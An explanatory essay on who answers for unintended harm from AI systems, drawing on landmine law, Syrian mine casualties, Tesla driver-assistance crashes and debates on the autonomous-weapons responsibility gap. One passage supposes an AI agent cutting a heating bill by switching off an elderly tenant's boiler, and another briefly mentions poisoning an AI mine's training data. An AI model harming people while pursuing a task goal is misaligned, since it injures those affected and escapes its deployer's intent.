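# Accountability for AI harms that no one intended: lessons from the law of landmines

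## Harm without a chosen victim: the basic ideas

Accountability for unintended AI harm concerns who must answer when an AI system injures someone nobody meant to injure. Landmines raised this problem before AI did, since the people who lay them seldom know who will step on them, and a mine may explode years after the fighting has ended. States have spent decades writing rules for such weapons, and diplomats now draw on those rules in talks about weapons that find their own targets. It is less clear whether the rules hold lessons for AI in general, because mines are built to injure people and most AI systems are built for other purposes.

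Nidal Ahmad has an olive farm near a former army camp in Aleppo, in northern Syria. For years he could not harvest it. Human Rights Watch reported in *Syria* (2025) that he went back to check on his land in December 2024, the month Bashar al-Assad's government fell, and lost a foot to a landmine. Armies lay mines around their positions to keep attackers out. Damian O'Brien of the Halo Trust, a mine-clearance organisation, says in the BBC's *Syrians returning home face deadly threat of landmines* that any Syrian army position is quite likely to have some. Whoever buried this one was presumably thinking of rebel fighters and had no reason to know of Ahmad.

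In IPS's *Hidden Danger* (2025), Amina al-Hassan describes returning with her family to the town of Kafranbel after Assad's fall. Her son went out to inspect the farmland near the house, did not see a mine among the weeds, and lost a leg. Mines and unexploded munitions killed or wounded at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, about 84% of them civilians, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual count, reported in ABC News's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Casualties in Syria rose by more than half, to 1,602, as people returned.

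In November 2023 Johna Story, aged 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y hit her at high speed and killed her. The car was using Full Self-Driving, an AI driver-assistance system that works from camera images and that a human driver must supervise. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and that the case was settled on undisclosed terms.

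Nothing suggests that Tesla's engineers or the driver had Story in mind, any more than the minelayer had Ahmad in mind. The similarity may not go much further, because a car that kills a pedestrian has failed, whereas a mine is designed to injure people.

### How a victim-activated weapon works

A victim-activated weapon is one that its victim sets off by coming near it or touching it. It needs a sensor, a trigger and a charge. The sensor registers a physical change, such as pressure from above or a tug on a wire. Once the change passes a set threshold, the trigger sets off the charge.

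The PMN, a Soviet-designed mine that volunteers dug out of the fields around Kafranbel, does all this mechanically. A person's weight pushes down a rubber-covered plate, which frees a spring-driven striker. The striker hits a detonator, which sets off the explosive. Volunteers also found the OZM-72 in these fields, which is usually set off by a tripwire. A small charge throws the body of the mine into the air, where it bursts and scatters metal fragments.

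The soldier makes the last human decision when he arms the device, a step called activation. After that, the device strikes when its sensor detects a particular pattern, called the target profile. For a PMN mine, the profile is roughly "something about as heavy as a person", which can fit a soldier or a child.

Designers can narrow the range of things that set off a mine. An anti-tank mine normally needs a load much heavier than a person, so someone on foot can usually cross it unharmed. But civilian vehicles can also be heavy enough to set it off. On 17 July 2026 Mundhir Ghazal, who had recently returned to Syria after more than ten years in Türkiye, was driving tomatoes to market near the city of al-Dumayr when an anti-tank mine exploded under his vehicle and killed him. *Syria's hidden war* (Jairoudieh, 2026) reports that the road ran near an abandoned army position.

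Some explosive devices look like mines but are fired by a person. A soldier can lie in cover, watch a path and fire a charge by cable or radio when he sees an enemy on it. Droege and Brehm, lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explained in 2025 that a device used in this way does not meet the legal definition of a mine, even if soldiers call it one. The explosive may be just as powerful, but a soldier looked at whoever was on the path and decided to fire, so an investigator can examine that decision and question the person who made it.

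### Autonomous weapons and AI agents

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. It may or may not use AI. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or sound, and the weapon strikes when their readings match a generalised target profile. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will hit, or precisely when or where. Much the same process sets off a mine, and the ICRC's definition includes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

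Armed forces already use more complex kinds, including defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Operators supervise almost all of these in real time and can call off an attack, and most operate only where there are no civilians. The definition excludes drones that only steer themselves and software that recommends targets for a person to approve.

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a user, then chooses and carries out a series of steps towards it, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. The user need not approve each step. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to cut the heating bill in a block of flats, and in January the agent turns off the boiler that serves an elderly tenant, who falls ill. The company that built the agent is its developer and the landlord is its deployer, although one organisation can be both. An agent is usually not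 a weapon, and nobody in this example chose a victim or even a kind of victim. The maker of a mine, by contrast, at least decided that it should go off under something with the weight of a person.

### Four questions about one injury

"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, who must pay, or who must prevent it from happening again. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can be four different parties.

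Lawyers commonly begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without a given act. If it would not have, the act is a cause, but many acts meet this test. Ghazal would have lived if a soldier had not laid the mine, if an officer had not ordered it, or if a factory had not made it. He would also have lived if he had taken the road his uncle recommended; his family told Jairoudieh that residents knew of the danger and that he took a shortcut. In this limited sense, the shortcut and the tomato harvest were also causes of his death. Courts therefore go on to ask which causes are close enough to the harm to count in law. Sometimes there is too little evidence to get that far. Ahmed Nayef al-Zgheib, a Syrian who lost a foot while dragging firewood along a river path, believed that he had stepped on an anti-personnel mine, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm what kind of explosive it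 was, which makes it harder to establish whose it was.

Blame depends on what a person knew, what they wanted and what they could have done instead. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning may cause a death and deserve no blame for it. A person can also deserve blame when no one is hurt. A soldier who mines a school playground has done something terrible even if a clearance team finds every mine before the children come back.

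Payment can follow a finding of blame, but the two are often separate. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, George McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone while his Tesla, on the company's older Autopilot system, went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it with Dillon Angulo. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that jurors assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. They awarded $19.5 million to her estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages for the two to share. McGee had already paid the plaintiffs under a private settlement. Tesla sought to overturn the verdict, arguing that he alone was to blame, so fault was still in dispute after the driver had paid and the jury had ordered the company to pay.

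Money can also come from those who had no part in the harm, such as insurers after an accident. Human Rights Watch urged Syria's transitional government and foreign donors to provide adequate payments for mine victims, and its argument did not depend on the donors having laid any mines.

Preventing the harm from happening again falls to whoever has the means now, and they may not have been involved originally. The soldiers who mined the fields of Idlib province have gone. The White Helmets, a Syrian civil defence organisation, told the BBC that they had cordoned off around 117 minefields in just over a month, though they lacked the expertise to clear them. They had also found maps that government forces left behind, and these records of the mines' locations, numbers and types may save lives.

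After Story's death, the same task fell partly to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system either did not detect that glare or a similar condition had impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. NHTSA has since moved the inquiry to a more advanced stage. If it finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel would consider whether the agency should force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA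 expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. The inquiry could lead to repairs, which the settlement with Story's daughter did not, but it does not determine what she was owed.

### Intent, recklessness, negligence and strict liability

Legal systems differ in their labels and in where they draw the lines, but four standards turn up again and again.

A person has *intent* when they act in order to bring about a result. Many legal systems also say a person intends a result if they know it is practically certain to follow from what they do. A man who throws a brick at a shop window because he wants to smash it intends the damage. Under the wider rule, so does a man who throws a brick at a till behind the window, knowing the glass will almost certainly break, even if he would prefer that it didn't.

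*Recklessness* means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without justification. A driver who is late for dinner overtakes on a blind bend. She does not want to hit anyone and hopes the other lane is empty, but she knows a car may be coming.

*Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A shopkeeper mops his floor, puts out no warning sign and goes to lunch, and a customer slips. Unlike the overtaking driver, who saw the danger and went ahead, the shopkeeper never thought that anyone might fall. That is no defence, because the test is what a reasonable shopkeeper would have thought of. But the harm must normally be foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in his position would have expected harm of that kind as a possible result. A fall on wet tiles is foreseeable, but a customer's rare allergy to ordinary floor soap probably is not.

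Under *strict liability* a person must pay for harm even if they were careful and did not intend it. In many American states, for example, a dog's owner is liable for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and was on a lead. The victim must still prove that this dog bit them, and the owner may have defences, such as that the victim was trespassing.

The minelayer is hard to place on this scale because he intends the mine to injure whoever steps on it, hopes that this will be an enemy soldier, and may well know that farmers use the field. No one suggests that Tesla's engineers wanted a pedestrian to die, but they are hard to place because the settlement did not determine whether they had been careless.

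### Criminal, civil and state responsibility

The standard that applies depends on the kind of responsibility at stake. In a criminal case, public authorities prosecute a person, and the court can punish them if it convicts, often with prison. Because the consequences are so severe, the prosecution must meet a high standard of proof, and for serious crimes it must usually show intent or something close to it. But some countries treat very gross negligence that causes death as a crime, and speeding is commonly an offence even if the driver didn't know they were over the limit. Some countries also prosecute companies, though courts can only fine or restrict them.

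Civil responsibility is mainly about payment. The injured person or their family sues a person or company for money, generally on a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case. Proving negligence is often enough, and under strict liability the claimant does not have to prove even that. Civil damages can also punish. In the Key Largo verdict, a civil jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

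State responsibility arises when a government breaks an obligation under international law. The state must then make amends by restoring what it took or damaged, paying compensation, or acknowledging the wrong. State responsibility does not carry prison sentences. A soldier's act in the course of duty counts as the act of his state, and a change of government does not normally end the state's obligation to make amends, because the state itself continues. One explosion can in principle lead to a trial of the officer who ordered the mines, a claim against a company that supplied them, and a demand on the state whose army laid them. Any one of these can fail while the others go ahead, for example if the officer has vanished or the company is bankrupt.

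### Prohibition in advance

All three kinds of responsibility usually apply after someone has been hurt. The alternative is to ban the dangerous thing beforehand, which states have sometimes done. The ICRC cites the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding laser weapons as cases where governments acted before armies had used the weapons widely. Governments acted late on anti-personnel mines, adopting the Mine Ban Convention only in 1997.

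A state that has joined the convention breaks it by laying an anti-personnel mine, even if no one ever steps on it, so an accuser does not have to prove whom the soldier meant to harm. But a ban also removes whatever good the banned thing might have done. Supporters of the mine ban think this loss is small, but the loss from banning driver-assistance software would have to be assessed separately. Liability leaves the activity lawful and attaches a financial cost to the harm, which gives operators a reason to be careful, but it offers little to a victim who cannot find anyone able to pay. Bans and liability can be used together.

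A ban also binds only the states that join it and covers only the weapons it names. The Mine Ban Convention now binds 162 countries, after Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew, and Syria had not joined when Human Rights Watch urged it to in 2025. The convention also does not cover anti-vehicle mines, the kind that killed Ghazal. Those fall under the general law of armed conflict and, for states that have accepted them, the rules on mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restrict how armies may use anti-vehicle mines but do not ban them.

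## How far an AI system resembles a landmine

Mines and many AI systems can injure people through the same sequence of events. Someone activates the system and stops deciding what it does. Time passes and conditions change. Then a sensor reading or other input fits a stored pattern, the system acts, and a person gets hurt.

Suppose a soldier arms an anti-tank mine on a farm track in March, when enemy armour is a few miles off. By June both armies have gone. In October a farmer drives a loaded lorry along the track and sets off the mine. Similarly, the landlord whose AI agent turned off a boiler in January might have set the agent to work in September, when turning the boiler off would have harmed nobody.

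The agent fits the sequence more loosely than the mine does. A mine compares one measurement with one threshold, but an agent works out its own next step, which the landlord may never have considered. The Tesla that killed Johna Story fits even less well, because its driver was supposed to keep supervising it. The car's cameras were also apparently working badly when it hit her, whereas a mine injures people when its sensor works.

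### Whether a mine is an autonomous weapon

The ICRC regards mines as autonomous weapons, which raises the question of when the attack begins. Lawyers disagree about this. The attack could begin only when a vehicle trips the sensor, or everything the weapon does after activation could count as one long attack. The ICRC holds that each time the weapon selects and strikes a target is a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated.

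The ICRC gives two reasons. First, the law of war requires a human to judge whether an attack is lawful, and no human has the chance to do so after activation. Second, states have accepted a similar approach for mines, since the CCW's amended protocol on mines applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment a soldier puts the mine in place.

The user must therefore judge every possible strike in advance, whoever or whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. The user must also allow for changes a reasonable person would foresee. An officer who activates a weapon against troop carriers at dawn, for twelve hours, has to consider the school bus that passes at three in the afternoon. If the officer ought to expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, the ICRC regards activating the weapon as an indiscriminate attack. An officer can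 probably judge this for one road and one day. But a mine may stay active for decades, and nobody can predict who will be using the land by then.

The German security researcher Sauer argues in *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024) that a tripwire mine is not autonomous at all. It is either off or on and selects nothing, so it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Sauer does see a crude autonomy in anti-tank mines whose sensors pick out heavy vehicles. A reader commenting on the ICRC's law and policy blog in 2016 argued instead that mines in general do select, because they don't go off when someone is too light or steps elsewhere.

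Much of this disagreement is about the word "select". Sauer uses it to mean something like telling one kind of target from another, while the ICRC means that the device, rather than a person, determines what it strikes. The ICRC's usage helps more in deciding who should answer for a death, because the last human decision comes at activation with either sort of mine. Sauer's usage draws attention to how much a designer could do to avoid harming the wrong people.

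His example is the PARM, a German anti-tank mine from the Cold War that stands beside a road and fires a warhead into the side of a passing tank. Its sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable across the road. A car can cross the cable safely, but a tank squeezes it enough to change the light inside, and the mine fires. A heavy civilian lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre might also set it off. The PARM switches itself off after a set period, but nobody can switch it off remotely.

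Sauer then imagines a successor that uses AI. It would fire only if a vehicle weighed as much as a tank and looked, sounded and gave off heat like a Russian T-72, and its operators could turn it off by radio. Since armies may already lawfully use the old PARM, he argues, they should prefer a mine that makes fewer mistakes and is easier to clear. His argument covers stationary weapons aimed at objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It would be much harder to make for a weapon aimed at people, since a farmer and a fighter can weigh the same and look and sound alike.

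Sauer acknowledges that an enemy might fool the new mine's sensors or corrupt the data used to train it. He also asks what error rate an army should accept, and mentions one false match in a million and one in ten million. Suppose an army places one of these mines beside a road that 2,000 civilian vehicles use each day. If the rate applies to each passing vehicle, the army should expect a wrongful explosion after about 500 days at the first rate and after nearly 14 years at the second. An officer who accepts either rate therefore knows roughly when to expect a victim, even without knowing who it will be.

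### The responsibility gap argument

Some philosophers and campaigners think that machines which learn will leave nobody to blame for the harm they do. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named the problem. With some help from later writers, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
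2. When a machine changes its own rules as it runs, neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do.
3. People who cannot predict what a machine will do do not control it.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So when such a machine does harm, it may be that nobody is responsible.

Matthias starts with how people treat ordinary machines. The maker tells the user what the machine will do, usually in a manual, and this gives the user control. Even without a written manual, people know what to expect from a candle. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down the house, we blame the user, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because the user had no reason to expect that.

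A machine that learns while in use can behave in ways its manual does not describe. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can adjust its walk to save its battery. It learns that galloping uses less power, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. Neither the parents nor Sony taught it to gallop. Matthias also points out that some systems learn by trial and error while in use, so they have to make mistakes to improve. He doubts that society will give up such machines, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen.

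Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He considers three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity: the people who designed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine. He rejects all three. The designers, for example, he argues, built the weapon to make choices that they would not control. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, treats the gap as something society will have to live with or find new concepts to deal with.

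Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) considers who could be held criminally responsible for a robot's actions. A robot cannot form a criminal intention, and punishing it would be pointless. An operator would be directly guilty of a war crime only if they deployed the robot intending to commit one. A programmer may not have foreseen what the robot would do. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but a robot without intentions commits no crime, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it. Victims who sued for money would face other obstacles, including the legal immunity of the American military and its contractors.

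Human Rights Watch adds that compensating victims of autonomous weapons without establishing fault would not close the accountability gap, because accountability should also deter and condemn. Its argument concerns blame and punishment much more than payment.

### What the minelayer shows about prediction

A minelayer cannot predict who will step on the mine, or when, but someone who lays a mine near a road or village knows that it will probably hurt somebody eventually. In a reply to the reader's comment on the 2016 ICRC blog post, its author calls this "a clear case of intent". Few people would call a soldier blameless if he mined the path to a village well and a girl lost her leg there. That moral judgement seems sound, though it doesn't settle whether a court could prove intent.

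If so, the argument does not justify its step from a lack of prediction to a lack of control. The soldier who laid a mine at the well did not know who the victim would be, but he knew that a mine can maim and that villagers need water. He could have put the mine somewhere else, fenced it off or not laid it at all. Being unable to predict who will be hurt therefore does not by itself create a responsibility gap.

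Defenders of the argument can reply that even the kind of thing a learning system will do is unpredictable. The soldier knows this about the mine, but the owners of the robot dog did not know that it would gallop. The blog's author draws a similar line between mines and active protection systems, which destroy incoming rocket-propelled grenades with a shotgun-like blast to protect a vehicle. Any soldier understands that a mine blows up if you step on it, but an officer who switches on a protection system may have no idea what could make it fire into a crowd.

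Learning after activation makes an AI system harder to predict. The legal scholar Neha Jain, whom Heller (2023) quotes in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that an autonomous weapon will be able to adapt how it pursues its programmers' ends, so they cannot fully predict its errors. The ICRC has a similar worry that machines in a swarm may behave together in ways that no single machine would. Users of a swarm could at best estimate the probability of what it will do.

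Mines can also do unexpected kinds of harm. Suppose a flood carries one out of a fenced minefield and leaves it on a beach twenty miles downstream. People would probably blame the soldier who laid it less than if he had buried it on the beach. They would blame him more if he knew the river flooded every spring.

This last variation suggests a weakness in the defenders' reply. A person who cannot foresee what a machine will do may still know that it is unpredictable. Heller, an international lawyer who rejects the gap as a reason to ban autonomous weapons, calls this "predictable unpredictability". An operator who has seen a weapon behave strangely and keeps using it can hardly claim ignorance when it does so again. The ICRC is stricter. It compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot adequately predict or explain to firing blind, and considers such use unlawful even the first time.

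Matthias gives the example of a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. In a footnote, he grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lift did that day. The minelayer's responsibility is of the first kind. We blame him for laying the mine, and we do not need a theory of how he controlled the explosion to do so.

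The narrower gap that remains covers cases in which people took reasonable care before activating a system, and it then did harm of a kind that nobody could have been expected to foresee. Society already tolerates some blameless accidents. Matthias's example is a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm, partly because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. We blame nobody and share the cost, as we do with other accidents through taxes and insurance. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a Cambridge volume, goes further and argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that it would not necessarily be a problem if they did.

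That is less reassuring the more common these cases become. Losing a rover now and then is tolerable, but a steady number of injured children would be harder to accept while the companies selling the robots kept the profits and everyone else shared the cost.

### Human mistakes in war

Human soldiers also kill civilians without anyone being guilty of a crime. Heller argues that a soldier who shoots a small child because he honestly mistakes the child's stuffed animal for a grenade has not committed a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly careless. He says the same of a bombardier when an unexpected wind blows his bombs into a nearby civilian area. Such errors are common. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% in Afghanistan.

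He concludes that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that human soldiers already leave. He also doubts that having many contributors widens this gap, because with more people involved there is a better chance that one of them knew of a flaw. Suppose a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may have known nothing of the flaw, while the programmer who tested it knew about it. A court could then convict the programmer of aiding the crime.

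Mistakes in war can kill many people, as in the two American strikes that open *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024). In 2015 American forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients, and a general told the Senate that they had hit it by mistake. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children from one aid worker's family, and the Pentagon later called it a "tragic mistake".

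Marta Bo, another international lawyer, answered Heller in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (*Harvard National Security Journal*, 2025). She agrees that the law seldom punishes mistakes in war but denies that this is inevitable. She attributes it partly to rules that concentrate on intended harm and partly to governments' unwillingness to pursue unintended harm. Drawing on Hathaway and Khan, she describes how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The analyst who estimated the casualties feels that the commander pushed for a low figure, and the commander feels entitled to rely on the analyst. AI adds more people and more steps to this process.

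Bo also objects to comparing human errors with machine errors, since armies mostly use humans and machines together. Her example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as possible targets for humans to approve. One source told the magazine +972 that staff spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male. If the system marks a shopkeeper and an officer approves the strike, it makes little sense to classify the death as either a human error or a machine error. The officer may have contributed very little to the decision.

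In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replied that some comparison with human soldiers is unavoidable. Soldiers are biased, tired and frightened, and no army can train them under a realistic fear of death. If a machine's unpredictable errors would kill fewer civilians than a soldier's predictable ones, he sees no moral case against the machine. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it, and thinks machines may outperform soldiers at sea or in the air well before they do so in cities, if they ever do.

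Heller is right that blameless killings alone don't justify a ban. But his reply mainly addresses how many people die, while Bo objects that no one may answer for those deaths. A weapon could halve the number of civilian deaths and still leave more of the remaining deaths unexplained. An army can also question a soldier who shot a child, retrain him or take away his rifle, and other soldiers don't necessarily share his error, whereas a flaw in a weapon's software may be present in every copy.

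### Differences that affect who answers

Because mines are made to injure people, an accuser can infer a good deal about their makers' purpose from the object alone. The same is not true of a lift or a heating agent, whose makers had other aims and usually lose out when an accident happens. AI weapons vary in how closely they resemble mines. An active protection system is designed to stop grenades, though its blast can kill someone standing nearby. A munition that circles over an area to find and destroy vehicles is much closer to a mine.

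An AI system may also have more contributors than a mine. A mine has a designer, a factory, an officer who orders its use and a soldier who buries it, and each can see fairly well what the others are doing. An AI system may also depend on people who label the training data, others who train and test the model, and companies that supply parts of it. Human Rights Watch fears that these contributors will blame one another. In *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, Kuwali describes a "chain of responsibility" meant to prevent this. Manufacturers would answer for defects and poor safeguards, programmers for software that would foreseeably cause violations of the law, commanders for using a weapon without proper supervision, and states for failing to review and regulate it.

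Tracing harm back to the people responsible requires records, and this may be easier with AI systems than with landmines. A mine carries no record of who laid it, and the White Helmets in Idlib were fortunate to find minefield maps. Software can be designed to log each instruction and sensor reading, but an army may refuse to release the logs, and they may show what a system did without showing why.

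Nobody watches most mines once the soldiers have left, and removing one means sending a person to dig it up. The user of an AI system can often watch it and switch it off. For weapons, the ICRC treats being able to do this as part of the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If an army can choose between two autonomous weapons, the duty to spare civilians may require it to use the one that its operators can stop in time. Responsibility then depends on more than the decision to activate the system, because a person who could have intervened may have to explain why they did not.

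That can be unfair to the person at the controls. Bo cites research on aviation accidents which found that responsibility stayed with the pilot as automated systems took over more of the flying. The officer with 20 seconds to approve a name could be in a similar position. Having an off switch makes someone responsible only if they have enough time and information to know when to use it.

Software updates have no real counterpart in a mine. The pressure threshold on a PMN mine stays where the factory set it, apart from rust and wear. A developer can change how an AI system behaves long after selling it, and in thousands of places at once. Matthias's account, in which the maker hands control to the user along with the manual, fits such a product poorly because the developer keeps much of the control.

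An update can also introduce a fault into a system that has already passed its tests. States must already review a weapon again after a change that alters how it works, and the ICRC applies this duty to machine learning that affects how a weapon selects or strikes its targets. Human Rights Watch asks whether a commander who learns of one robot's unlawful act is on notice about that robot alone, or about every robot with the same programming. If the software is identical, the commander seems to be on notice about all of them, because whatever led one copy to misread a scene will probably lead the others to misread it too.

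## Why states banned anti-personnel mines

Governments stopped judging anti-personnel mines one minefield at a time and came to distrust them all, much as a commander might distrust every robot with the same faulty software. This took ninety years, starting with sea mines in 1907, and in that time governments tried timers, fences, maps and sentries.

### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks

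Two general rules apply to mines, as to any weapon, one about the weapon itself and the other about how people use it.

The rule about weapons is part of customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined, because they generally follow it and accept it as law. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists it as Rule 71, which forbids the use of weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC looks at a weapon's normal or expected uses, so a weapon that could be used lawfully only in very unusual circumstances would still count as indiscriminate.

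The rule about attacks appears in Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* explains the three kinds of attack it covers. The first is an attack aimed at no specific military target, such as shelling a town because the enemy is somewhere in it. The second uses a weapon that nobody can direct at such a target. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined cluster bombs on this ground in 1996. The third uses a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot control. The American air force gives the example of a biological weapon, since germs released over a barracks can spread to the nearest town.

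A mine can comply with the rule about weapons even when a particular use of it breaks the rule about attacks. Suppose an army lays anti-personnel mines across a mountain pass in front of its trenches, miles from any village, and fences and guards the field. Hardly anyone but an attacking soldier will walk there. If the army lays mines from the same crate on the path between a village and its market, that is an indiscriminate attack. But the mine seems to have at least one lawful use, in the mountain pass, and a defender of the weapon will say such uses are normal.

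Campaigners disagree. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, calls mines inherently indiscriminate because nobody can lay one to hit a specific person. That standard is too strict, since the law requires a specific military target, not a specific person, and a howitzer crew can't pick out a specific person either. The campaigners' argument about time is stronger. The ICRC says that uncontrollable effects are those that escape control "in time and space", which seems to fit a mine that is still active thirty years after the war ends.

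Even so, existing law did not clearly prohibit the weapon, so states that wanted to ban it needed a treaty. When states wrote the mine protocols of 1980 and 1996, they copied the first two kinds of indiscriminate attack into their definition but left out uncontrollable effects, the kind that best describes mines. Customary Rule 81 requires armies that use landmines to take particular care to minimise their indiscriminate effects, which would make little sense if all landmines were already unlawful. The rule also covers anti-vehicle mines, however, so it doesn't settle whether anti-personnel mines were lawful. Droege and Brehm (2025), in *Anti-personnel mines*, say only that the weapon is indiscriminate by nature "in the view of some".

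### Sea mines in 1907

Mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking merchant and fishing boats after the peace. Governments responded with Hague Convention VIII. According to the US State Department's text, navies could lay unanchored contact mines only if the mines became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. The convention also prohibited laying mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop merchant ships, and it required navies to take precautions to protect peaceful shipping.

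The drafters noticed that a mine is more dangerous to bystanders once nobody controls it, so they wanted it to become harmless at that point. Later rules on land mines used the same idea, with longer time limits.

The convention had two serious weaknesses. It applied to a war only if every country fighting in it had joined, so a single non-member could release all the others from its rules. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article on the treaty's history, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since. The convention also covered only mines that explode on contact, so it did not restrict the influence mines that navies went on to build, which are set off by a passing ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. The article finds that the convention nonetheless shaped the customary law on sea mines.

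### Land mines in 1980 and 1996

In 1980, states adopted the CCW and its Protocol II on mines and booby-traps. The protocol banned armies from using mines indiscriminately and required them to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. In a town where no ground fighting was under way or imminent, they could lay mines by hand only close to an enemy military target, or if they protected civilians with measures such as signs, sentries or fences. If they scattered mines from aircraft or by artillery, they had to record the location accurately or fit each mine with a mechanism to neutralise it.

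These rules had large gaps. The protocol mainly covered wars between states, but many of the worst minefields of the period were left by civil wars, in countries such as Angola and Cambodia. Armies had to record minefields they had planned in advance, but only had to try to record others, probably including mines dropped by a fleeing platoon. The protocol also set no minimum reliability for neutralising mechanisms. According to the ICRC, states soon judged the protocol insufficient and rewrote it in 1996.

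Amended Protocol II extends to civil wars and is much more exact. An army that lays ordinary anti-personnel mines by hand must mark the edge of the field, fence it or otherwise keep civilians out, and have soldiers monitor it. It must also record where the mines are. An army also may not treat separate targets in a town as a single target. For example, if a town contains a barracks, a fuel depot and a radio mast, its enemy can't scatter mines over everything in between.

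Fences don't suit mines delivered by artillery, so the protocol relies on timers for these. Its Technical Annex sets a reliability standard. Suppose artillery scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines and all of them arm. No more than 10%, or 1,000 mines, may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, such as a battery that runs flat. Together, the two mechanisms must ensure that no more than one mine in a thousand, or ten of the 10,000, can still function after 120 days. If 1,000 mines survived the first 30 days, the back-up would have to disable at least 990 of them.

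The 990 mines that deactivate also cause problems, because a farmer who finds one cannot tell that its battery is dead. Droege and Brehm point out that clearance teams must treat every such mine as hazardous. Until their timers run out, the mines are also as indiscriminate as any other mines.

The fencing rules have a different weakness. If enemy action drives an army out of the area and makes compliance impossible, the protocol excuses the army from maintaining the fence and guard until it regains control. This exception is reasonable because an army can't patrol land the enemy holds, but civilians may lose the protection when the front line moves, which is also when villagers flee across the fields or return to them.

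### The Mine Ban Convention of 1997

Talks under the CCW work by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how supporters of a ban negotiated outside the CCW instead. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. At the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months and sign a finished treaty. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 of them did so. This process was fast, but the governments least willing to give up mines could stay away, and the United States, Russia and China never joined.

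A member promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, buy, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It must destroy its stocks within four years, and it cannot use reservations to opt out of parts of the treaty. Members must also help survivors and clear mines.

Article 2(1) defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The explosion must also be one that would disable, wound or kill somebody. "Presence, proximity or contact" prevents the problem that weakened the 1907 convention, since a designer cannot escape the definition by swapping a pressure plate for a heat sensor. The 1996 protocol's almost identical definition said "primarily designed", which might have allowed a maker to argue that hurting people was only a mine's secondary purpose, and the 1997 drafters dropped "primarily".

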